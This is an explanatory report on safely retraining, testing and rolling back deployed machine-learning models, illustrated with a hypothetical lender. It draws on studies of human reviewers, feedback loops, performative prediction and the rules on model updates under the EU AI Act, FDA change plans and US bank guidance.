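Here N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retrains, alerts and rollbacks, and each C is the penalty for one of them, measured in wrong predictions. The penalty for an alert is 5% of the penalty for a retrain, and the penalty for a rollback is 20%. Suppose a retrain costs the lender as much as 100 wrong decisions. A month with 9,500 correct decisions out of 10,000, one retrain, two alerts and one rollback scores 9,500 − 100 − 10 − 20, or 9,370. If the new model is one percentage point more accurate, it prevents 100 errors a month, which offsets the retrain's penalty in the first month.

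The researchers tested RAR and six other policies on 13 data streams, none of which involved lending. All the streams came from real data, such as electricity prices, flight delays and weather, but five had added drift or corruption.

They had expected RAR to do best overall, but it didn't. When one retrain counted the same as one error, either constant retraining or retraining after each drift alarm had the highest average score on every stream. On four streams, RAR clearly beat both of those policies and the policy of never retraining, but only when a retrain counted as a number of errors within a certain range. That range was 41 to 1,013 errors on one stream and 237 to 961 on another. Below the range it was better to retrain more freely, and above it not to retrain at all.

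If a wrong decision costs the lender €200 on average and a retrain costs €40,000, including validation and paperwork, a retrain costs as much as 200 errors, which is within three of the four ranges. If the lender also counts the harm to applicants and puts the average error at €1,000, the figure falls to 40, below all four ranges. The best policy can therefore depend on whose losses the lender counts.

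RAR did retrain early less often than the policy that followed every alarm. On the five streams where the researchers added drift or corruption at a known point, RAR retrained before that point between an eighth and a third as often. On one stream it did so twice per run, compared with 17 times. Some of those early retrains may have been justified, because the original data could already contain drift. But RAR had lower net utility than the alarm-driven policy on four of the five streams.

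When a retrain carried the same penalty as one error, removing the canary stage from RAR raised net utility on 11 of the 13 streams. This also removed rollback, since RAR can roll back only during a canary stage. In a related comparison, the canary rejected many candidates that would have helped. Under subtle corruption, RAR finished almost 26,000 points behind alarm-driven retraining on a stream of about 539,000 cases, even with rollback.

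These results are weak grounds for removing the canary from a system that makes decisions about people. Net utility counts a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equally serious, and Sadeghian and colleagues say the rankings might change if the two were weighted differently. It also doesn't account for who is affected, so a candidate that makes fewer errors overall scores higher even if all its new errors affect applicants under 25. A faulty candidate that refused everyone would turn away about 67 of the lender's applicants a day in a 20% canary, compared with 333 after a full release. A lender might accept a somewhat lower average score for that protection.

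A canary release creates a fairness problem because two identical applicants can get different answers on the same day, depending on which model scores them. The lender also has to record which model it used for each decision, or it can't give accurate reasons for a refusal.

### Gates that protect particular groups

A comparison of overall accuracy can miss that a candidate model has become worse at something important. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIFT, a system that sorts business documents and has a promotion gate for this problem. The operator names critical classes, such as non-disclosure agreements. For each one, the software calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of documents in the class that the model finds with the share of documents it assigns to the class that belong there. The software blocks a candidate whose F1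 score on any critical class is lower than the current model's.

The software also scores the candidate on a frozen test set, a fixed collection of examples that it never uses for training. If overall accuracy or accuracy on a critical class drops, the software blocks the candidate and holds it for a person. If the operator names no critical classes, every candidate passes the first check.

Răduță and colleagues, who work for the company that makes SIFT, tested the first check on news articles, with business news as the critical class. They deliberately mislabelled 60% of the business articles in the training data. The gate blocked the resulting candidate, whose F1 score for business news was 0.345, compared with 0.609 for the existing model. It also let through two candidates that had improved. But a fall that large is easy to detect, and the test doesn't show how well the gate handles a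 drop of one or two points.

The lender could adapt the idea by naming "creditworthy applicants under 25" as a critical class. Sadeghian and colleagues also recommend adding conditions for subgroups to the retraining process. The lender would need to allow for chance. If it protected five groups and tolerated no drop in any of them, a candidate exactly as good as the current model would pass only about one time in 32, assuming the five results were independent. Allowing a small margin would fix this, but it would also let through some real losses for those groups.

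Frozen test sets can also go out of date, a problem Răduță and colleagues did not test. Suppose the lender freezes 1,000 applications from a period of low interest rates. Some of those borrowers repaid then but would default at today's rates. A candidate that has learned the new pattern would be marked wrong on their cases, and the gate would block it. The lender has to replace such cases after real drift. It can keep tests whose answers shouldn't change, such as whether two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex get the same score. The test answers should also come from a different source than the training data, particularly if the lender trains on its reviewers' overrides.

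### Setting thresholds again

A lender may need to change its pass mark even if its model still ranks applicants well. If interest rates rise and borrowers who scored 120 points, the lender's pass mark, start defaulting 13% of the time instead of 10%, the lender is taking more risk than it chose and may need to raise the mark. Retraining can also change the risk that a score represents, so that 120 points means an 8% risk of default. The lender then has to reset the pass mark and the referral band before using the new model, and restore the old settings if it rolls back to the previous one.

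In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested how much a new threshold can achieve by itself. They used a model that sorts short requests and passes a request to a person when its confidence is too low. The target was at least 95% accuracy on the requests the model handled alone. They introduced drift and checked whether the model met this target on each later batch of 500 requests. The table shows how often each policy missed it.

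| Policy | New topics appeared | Some labels swapped meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 94% of batches | 96% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Keep the model and reset the threshold for every batch | 37% | 21% |

Resetting the threshold worked best because the software sent more uncertain cases to people. People had to review 302 of every 1,000 requests when new topics appeared and 572 when labels changed meaning. At the higher rate, the lender's reviewers would receive 5,720 applications a month and have about seven minutes for each. Brom and Weigang had not planned this comparison, and even the best policy often missed the target. They conclude that a person needs to decide what to do about the model after such large drift.

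### How long the lender's canary would take

Suppose the lender's current model is right 95% of the time and a candidate only 94%. To detect that difference reliably, the lender needs enough decisions from each model. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the number for each model is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 0.01² ≈ 8,100

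The two groups together need 16,200 decisions. At 10,000 applications a month, split evenly, that takes 1.6 months. If repayment outcomes take another year, the lender gets its answer about 14 months after the canary began, and by then the economy may have changed.

A smaller canary exposes fewer people but takes longer. If the candidate decides 10% of applications, it needs to make only about 4,800 decisions, because the comparison group is much larger. Over the almost five months this takes, the weaker candidate makes about 48 extra errors, compared with 81 in the even split.

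A shadow run can need fewer cases because both models score the same applications. Sadeghian and colleagues calculate that detecting a one-point difference takes between 1,695 and 6,782 cases with known outcomes, depending on how often only one of the models is right. Those figures are based on RAR's lenient standard for promotion, and the usual 5% standard would roughly double them. The 600 cases in Canary-2 are enough to detect differences of about two to three points.

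At the lender, a retrained model that fixed 250 errors and made 150 new ones would differ from the old model on 4% of applications. By the same method, a shadow run would need about 3,100 applications at the usual standards. The models would differ on only about 125 of these, and only those 125 can be used to tell which model is better. Experts could spend 42 minutes on each and finish in less than 90 hours altogether. The lender would be relying on the experts' judgment instead of repayment records, and that judgment could be wrong. But the lender would have an answer within weeks, and no applicant would have received the retrained model's decision.

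A short canary can still reveal serious faults. If a candidate model approves nobody, or gives every applicant the same score, the lender can see this the same day without waiting for repayments.

### How rollback fails

Rollback restores a model that has worked before, along with its known faults. Suppose the lender retrained because the old model didn't account for second jobs. If it later rolls back because the new model handles students badly, it will again wrongly refuse applicants with second jobs. The lender needs a list of each version's known faults so it can tell reviewers which ones have returned.

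The old model may also no longer fit the data it receives. Suppose the lender changed its application form from monthly to annual income when it installed the new model. After a rollback, the old model would read €26,400 a year as €26,400 a month and approve people who can't afford the loan. To avoid this, the lender has to restore the matching form, data processing and thresholds along with the model, and test them together on recent applications before using them.

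Even a perfect rollback changes only future decisions. Suppose a lender's faulty model was wrong 8% of the time, up from 5% with the old model, and decided 7,000 applications before the lender noticed. It made about 210 extra errors. To find the people affected, the lender has to rescore those applications with a sound model and reopen the cases where the decision changes. It can do this only if it kept the original data and recorded which version made each decision.

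### Knight Capital

In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital made a software fault worse by removing its newest code. The code contained trading rules rather than a machine-learning model, but a lender could also make a fault worse by restoring an old model. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the events. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

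Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. Its order-routing software still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

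Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Installing the code in stages probably couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the programme's orders didn't start until 1 August.

Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop.

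Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders with the flag kept arriving and activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

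The order says that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the events, and that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the system would have stopped it from sending new orders even before anyone understood the fault.

The lender can also stop its software if someone on duty has the authority. A two-day halt would delay about 670 applications, which is inconvenient but well within the 30 days US lenders have to make a decision. A bank that uses software to freeze suspicious payments has less time, because fraud continues while the software is off. It would need a simpler set of rules ready to take over.

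## How do a changing model and its reviewers affect each other?

An experiment with doctors suggests that reviewers could easily miss a fault in a lender's model, even though they see its outputs every day. If they do, repayment data may not reveal the fault for a year, and the lender can't roll back the model until somebody finds it.

### Do reviewers notice when a model gets worse?

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system suggested an answer for each recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, then made it fail in stages. Its suggestions were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of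 the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them classified each sound before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Their unaided first answers did not get detectably worse over the four blocks. From the second block on, answers given after seeing the AI's advice were more accurate than the AI's own but less accurate than the unaided ones, so the advice was making people less accurate.

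Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

Every suggestion in the last block was wrong, so participants' accuracy there was also their catch rate. At 58%, it was close to the 60% assumed for the hypothetical lender's reviewers. People can therefore correct more than half of a model's errors without realising that the model has failed. To realise it, they would have to notice that they were disagreeing with the model more often and blame the model instead of themselves. The participants may have blamed themselves, though Schlicker and colleagues call this explanation tentative. Among those who first answered unaided, confidence in those answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although the answers were as good as before.

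Judging before seeing the suggestion did not help, although it had looked promising as a remedy for anchoring. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does not support the idea that judging first protects against a failing model.

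The experiment was also artificial. A real model would rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally have a patient to examine. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness might have affected the results, though the steady unaided answers make that less likely. The mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret, because they could have confused participants as well as warned them.

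### The scoring fault in Allegheny County

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County coped better with a real fault. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so screeners saw incorrect scores for some families, though most of those scores were close to the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017.

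The tool scored calls from 1 to 20 and labelled investigation "mandatory" for the families with the highest risk of a foster placement. A screener could decline to investigate these calls only with a supervisor's approval. Screeners sent 66% of the calls with this label for investigation, but only 57% of those that had received it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

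The investigations suggest that these were good choices. Among investigated families with scores in the same range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. No such result exists for the families it didn't investigate.

The screeners could still listen to the caller and check the county's records, which contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would do as well. In the heart-sound experiment, the participants had little information except the recording that the AI was supposedly analysing too, and they had just heard that the AI was 96% accurate.

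The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, people corrected many individual outputs, but there is little sign that most of them recognised the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the screeners might have detected the database problem if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they hadn't. The county's data also came from ordinary operations rather than an experiment, so the calls with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways.

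The lender can count its reviewers' overrides to find a fault that the reviewers miss. Suppose the model's error rate rises from 5% to 8% while the reviewers' catch rate stays at 60% and their false-override rate at 4%. Their overrides would rise from 680 to 848 a month. Each reviewer would make about eight a day instead of six or seven. Nobody would notice that change from memory, but the rise in the monthly total is much larger than chance would explain, so the lender could investigate within weeks. This warning would fail if the reviewers began to doubt themselves and stopped overriding the model.

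Reviewers can also hide a fault by correcting its effects. At Meta, an automated judge rated conversations between businesses' chatbots and their customers, and people reviewed its work. After the judge had been in use for more than a year, an audit found that it was no better than chance at detecting failures caused by the chatbot's own limitations. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) reports that the judge's separate components had all looked acceptable and that the joint process with people had been making up for its weakness.

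### What an update does to reviewers' knowledge

Reviewers can also have trouble when a model improves. Over several months, the lender's reviewers might learn that the model often misjudges people with second jobs but is usually right about salaried employees. If a retrained model handles second jobs well but misjudges employees who have just changed jobs, the reviewers will still focus on files with second jobs and could miss the new errors.

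Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score, C:

C = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

Suppose the lender's candidate model fixes 300 of the old model's 500 errors and makes 200 new ones. It gets 400 of 10,000 applications wrong, so its accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. Of the 9,500 applications the old model got right, the candidate gets 9,300 right, so C is 97.9%.

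The lender's C of 97.9% looks better than it is, because both models are right about most applications. Even if all 400 of the candidate's errors were new, C would still be 95.8%. The lender's score is halfway between that worst case and a perfect result, so half of the errors that reviewers now have to find are ones they have never seen this model make.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with an online game. Workers saw a series of objects and either accepted an AI's judgment of whether each was defective or judged the object themselves. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, while judging it themselves earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as failing on all blue squares. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better when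 the update introduced no new errors, but when it introduced some, they did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

The same could happen at the lender. Suppose its reviewers catch 60% of the familiar errors but only 30% of the new ones. They would fix 180 of the candidate's 400 errors but wrongly override 4% of its correct decisions, or 384. That would leave 604 wrong decisions a month, compared with 580 under the old model. The reviewers would improve as they learned the new pattern, but if that took six weeks and the lender retrained every month, each model would be replaced before they had learned its errors.

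Ordinary retraining does not account for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained one credit-risk model on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The second was more accurate, but it kept only 66% of the first model's correct answers with a simple method and 63% with a neural network. A lender that adds one month of data to several years' worth should see much less change.

Developers can reduce the number of new errors by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

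total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old model got right

A higher λ makes the new model more likely to keep the old one's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy more. After real drift, the lender should use recent cases to decide which of the old model's answers count as correct. Otherwise the penalty would preserve answers that are no longer correct.

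Reviewers also need to know what has changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for a user's inability to understand how or why an update changed a system. In one of his examples, a doctor enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily the right one. Hatherley considers explanations that compare the old and new versions, among other remedies, but finds that each has risks or serious limits. The lender could at least show its reviewers some applications on which the old and new models disagree, and then repeat its seeded-error test.

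### When reviewers' decisions train the next model

The lender may be tempted to train its next model on final decisions because they are available the same day, while repayment records take a year. The new model would then learn to repeat the reviewers' mistakes as well as the previous model's.

If the reviewers examine all 10,000 applications at the usual rates, they miss 200 of the old model's errors and wrongly override 380 correct outputs. Their final decisions therefore contain 580 mistakes when used as training labels, compared with 500 in the model's own outputs. Of the 680 decisions the reviewers changed, 380 (56%) are wrong, compared with about 2% of the decisions they left alone.

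If the next model learned to reproduce these decisions perfectly, reviewers who decided as before would agree with it every time, up from 93.2% of the time with the old model. It would also score 100% on a test that treated their decisions as correct. But its real accuracy would be 94.2%, down from the old model's 95%. An actual model would not copy the reviewers perfectly and might average out their random mistakes, but it would learn any mistake they made consistently, such as refusing people with unfamiliar foreign payslips.

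Agreement can also rise because reviewers have stopped checking. Luo and Gao warn that "agreement is not fidelity", since people who almost never report a problem will usually agree with each other. Late in their study, the human reviewers' labels always matched the audit's reference labels. Luo and Gao concluded that they could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, not that it had become perfect.

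*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a more dangerous version of this loop. A model in an intensive care unit wrongly predicts that a patient will die, so doctors switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the data used to train the next version. In simulations that assumed every such false alarm would come true, repeated updates made models worse. A worsening model can appear stable or even improving when it is evaluated on the corrupted records.

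A shadow run can't reveal this problem because nobody acts on the candidate's outputs. Keeping the original training data helped in the simulations. Frequent updates did the most damage when each one discarded older cases. Adam and colleagues also tried to find the corrupted labels afterwards, but none of the methods they tested did better than chance on credit data.

### Refused applicants leave no outcome

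A model trained on repayment records doesn't directly copy reviewers' decisions, but the lender has no such records for the people it refused. If the lender labels them all as defaulters, the next model will learn to refuse similar people. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the same mistake in medicine, where a "negative" label may mean only that nobody tested the patient.

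Leaving refused applicants out of the data causes a different problem. In the earlier example, reviewers approved 100 people whose risk of default the model put at 12%, and only seven defaulted. Suppose the reviewers had chosen people with a signed contract for a better job, which the model has no input for. The new training data would show that most of these people repaid despite low incomes, but not that they had contracts, so the retrained model might underestimate the risk of lending to people with low incomes. If software then approved similar applicants who had no such contract, more of them would default than the model predicted.

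Random approvals, like those used to test high-side overrides, would help here too. If the lender randomly approves 30 of the 3,000 people it would otherwise refuse each month, each of the 30 represents 100 applicants and should count for more in training. After a year, the lender would have made 360 such loans. If a fifth of these borrowers defaulted, the lender would have taken on 72 defaults to get this information, and the borrowers would have suffered too. The lender should therefore leave out anyone who plainly couldn't afford the loan, even though it would then learn nothing about that group.

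### Decisions that change the outcome

Even complete repayment records can mislead the lender, because the lender's own decisions affect whether people repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it considers them risky, which makes default more likely.

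Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the lender's standard rate. For each percentage point of predicted risk, the lender adds enough interest to raise the default rate by 0.4 points:

actual risk = 6% + 0.4 × predicted risk

If the model predicts a 6% default rate, 8.4% of the group default. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 8.4%, and 9.4% of the group default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it helps to produce gives the same model.

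If each point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points, the predictions would go from 6% to 13.2% and then 21.8%, and would keep rising. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss that training minimises curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of that loss changes as the data or the model changes. Each round of retraining leaves the model at most εβ/γ times as far from the stable model as it was before. If the lender's model minimises squared error, γ/β is 1, so the predictions settle when ε is 0.4, but the condition fails when ε is 1.2.

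A cut-off can break this condition because a small change in a prediction can cause a large change in how people are treated. Schools, for example, may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. Suppose the help works and these students graduate. A model retrained on their results might predict that similar students will succeed, and the school would stop helping them. Those students would then fail, and the next model would lead the school to restore the help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a simple mathematical example to show that retrained models can alternate like this forever.

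Farina and Perdomo also prove that choosing at random among the successive models of a suitable learning algorithm produces a stable mixture, no matter how people respond to the predictions. A lender that did this would create the same unfairness between identical applicants as a canary release does.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. When the lender's model settles at 10%, its predictions are accurate on average, but four of the ten percentage points come from the extra interest the lender charges because of those predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that cause harm without any drop in their measured performance. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which the only stable model is the worst available, when each model is judged by its errors on the data it produces.

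A useful model can also appear to get worse. CHARTwatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. If they respond and the patient recovers, the warning can look like a false alarm in the data. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* that each retraining on such data would reduce a common measure of CHARTwatch's accuracy by less than two percentage points, but that the losses would add up.

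This makes it risky to replace a score that people already act on. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) warns that the replacement can misstate people's risk, and mentions credit scoring as one possible setting. For example, if doctors visit patients with high scores and keep them out of hospital, a new score based on those results may rate similar patients as low-risk. The visits would then stop if the new score replaced the old one. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, developers in Scotland had to consider such effects when they updated a score for emergency hospital admissions, because general practitioners could already see the previous version.

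The original theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This is less realistic with human reviewers, who may catch fewer errors when they are tired and more once they know the model better. Farina and Perdomo extend their results to data that depend on every model used so far, but a lender would still find it hard to predict how its reviewers will change.

### Keeping some labels independent

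The lender may be unable to find corrupted labels later, so it needs to keep some labels free of the model's influence when it creates them. Adam and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of cases and recording an expert's opinion just before and just after the expert sees the model's prediction. The gap between the two opinions shows how much the model influenced the expert. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first failed to protect the final answers, but the first answers stayed accurate while the AI got worse. The lender could therefore use first judgments as labels even if they don't improve its decisions.

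In a process Luo and Gao describe, an automated judge and a human reviewer label the same conversation without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides. For one chatbot, this process was right 82% of the time about whether the customer's task had been completed, compared with 76% for the judge alone and 68% for people alone. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and auditors sometimes had to correct the reference labels.

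Suppose the lender picks 200 applications a month at random and gives a reviewer 30 minutes to judge each one without seeing the model's output. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the model is right 95% and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 28 applications. An expert who spends 42 minutes on each of those would need about 20 hours. This would take about 120 of the 700 hours that the lender's five reviewers have for casework.

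The reviewer and the model would both be wrong about roughly one of the 200 applications, and because they agreed, nobody would recheck it. Experts should therefore check some of the agreed cases too, as in a blind second review. Even if they checked 200 of these and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

Reviewers who correct labels may also need help finding the bad ones. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, asked 120 people to correct boxes a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. Without guidance, people mostly adjusted boxes that were already accurate. Colours showing where the model was uncertain directed them to the boxes that needed work, and the labels improved slightly. The colours would help less with mistakes the model makes confidently.

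The way the lender asks for labels also matters. Epping and colleagues asked people to judge from images how likely each cell was to be cancerous, then adjusted the answers for systematic bias. Models trained on the adjusted answers were better at detecting the rare cancerous cells. The lender's reviewers could similarly give a probability of default instead of choosing between "approve" and "refuse".

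The lender should also mark each label with its origin, so that it can decide how to use it:

| Origin of label | Main weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | Takes a year; exists only for people who received loans | Training, with extra weight for loans approved at random |
| Model output that a reviewer left unchanged | May repeat the model's own error | Training only with caution; not for testing accuracy |
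| Reviewer's override | May be the reviewer's error | Training after someone has checked the reason |
| Judgment made before seeing the output | Takes time; records an opinion, not a repayment | Testing candidate models |

Marking each label's origin also lets the lender leave out the labels that a model is most likely to have influenced. Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to remove patients who triggered a warning but did not deteriorate. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, the best remedy for the intensive-care model was to drop every case it had flagged. But a lender that dropped every applicant its model rated as risky would have almost no examples left of the people it finds hardest to judge, so it would depend even more on the loans it had approved at random.

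## Which model updates need approval before release?

If the hypothetical lender retrains its model every month, the version approved in January is replaced in February. Approving every version separately would be slow and would mostly repeat the previous month's work. But applying the January approval to every later version would provide very little oversight, because retraining can change which applicants the model gets wrong.

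To determine which updates need approval, the EU's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices let a developer describe future changes in advance. Bank supervisors largely leave each bank to decide which changes need a new review.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For credit scoring, the provider does this itself, so a lender that builds its own model also assesses it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*.

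Article 3(23) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as a change that meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment, and the change either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A lender that began using its loan scores to screen job applicants would alter the purpose without changing the model.

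A refit is a substantial modification only if it meets both conditions. An unplanned refit that leaves the system compliant therefore does not count. A planned refit that makes the model unacceptably inaccurate does not count either, but the lender would still be breaking the accuracy requirement.

Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble describes these systems as adapting automatically, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a refit that an employee starts by hand each month. This may not matter much, since the general definition of a substantial change excludes planned changes.

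It matters more how specific the plan has to be. "We will retrain when necessary" would allow almost any update. Under a more useful plan, the lender would refit the model each month, using the same inputs and the latest three years of loans, and install the result only if it passed tests named in the plan. Someone checking the lender's records could then tell whether an update followed the plan.

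The duty in Article 15(4), which also concerns systems that continue to learn, applies even to planned changes. The provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loop. A lender that trains each model on its reviewers' final decisions has such a loop, so it could plan its refits carefully enough to avoid a new assessment and still breach Article 15(4).

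The 2026 amendment appears to have left these rules unchanged. The Commission's proposal kept the definition of substantial modification, and the definition isn't among the eight topics in CMS's guide to the adopted text. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, reports that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the subject in June 2026. These may make the definition easier to apply.

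To keep the exemption for systems already on the market, the lender also has to know what counts as a change. CMS's condition, that the design "remains unchanged", could mean that any retraining ends the exemption. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* describes a looser condition, under which only significant design changes end it. The Act's preamble supports the looser reading and treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

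That equivalence is hard to apply to an exempt model, because its provider may never have carried out an initial conformity assessment and so may have no list of planned changes to compare an update with. A lender in this position would have a better argument if it had written down its refit procedure before the rules took effect.

### Change plans for medical devices

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer submit specified future changes together with the device. The plan has three parts:

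- The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how it will make and test each one, including the data it will use and the results a new version must achieve.
- The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can install a version that follows it without another submission. This exemption does not cover changes outside the plan or versions that fail the tests. The update also must not change the device's intended use.

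In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart, and the manufacturer used such a plan for later modifications. The approach suits image-guidance software because a developer can test a retrained version on stored scans that specialists have already rated. The results arrive within days, and what counts as a good heart image will not change by next year.

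The same approach could work for any model that changes often and in similar ways. The authority reviews the range of changes and the tests once, instead of every version. It doesn't have to trust the developer's opinion of each new model, because the developer committed to a pass mark before seeing the results.

A lender could write a similar plan for its monthly refits, but its tests would be weaker. Repayment records take a year to accumulate, so a rule that each candidate must predict repayment at least as well as the current model would test candidates on last year's economy. The lender would need to add quicker evidence, such as expert judgments of cases where the two models disagree. It also couldn't specify in advance the right response to a recession nobody expected. For that situation, it could usefully specify only who decides and what happens to applications in the meantime.

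Plans that approve updates in advance are a poor fit for decisions about values. When Cigna considered adding the nerve-damage test to its PXDX list, it could have described the change precisely and checked that the software applied it correctly. Those checks would not have shown whether refusing more than 17,800 claims a year was fair to patients. An insurer with advance permission to add tests to the list could have added many without anyone reconsidering whether the refusals were fair.

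Medical plans have their own problems. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits of FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of transparency and missing technical details. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how reliable a model is or how an update changed it. The FDA may have seen more than the public did, but no outside authority would read the plan of a lender that assesses its own credit model.

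### US bank guidance since April 2026

For fifteen years, US banks followed the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC and the FDIC, the other two main federal bank supervisors, issued the same text. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

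The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

SR 26-2 has no separate rule for material changes to a model. Validation, the check that a model performs as expected, generally comes before first use. The timing and depth of later validation depend on several factors, including how often and how much the model changes. Banks also monitor whether the model still works as customers and markets change. If results differ meaningfully from expectations, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model.

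The agencies want objective experts to challenge models, and those experts need enough independence and influence to get a model changed. But SR 26-2 doesn't require a separate department, because the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explained why independence matters, warning that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. At the lender, sales staff would probably complain about an update that refused more applicants, but might not question one that approved too many. The agencies dropped this warning in 2026, but people who use models still have the same incentive.

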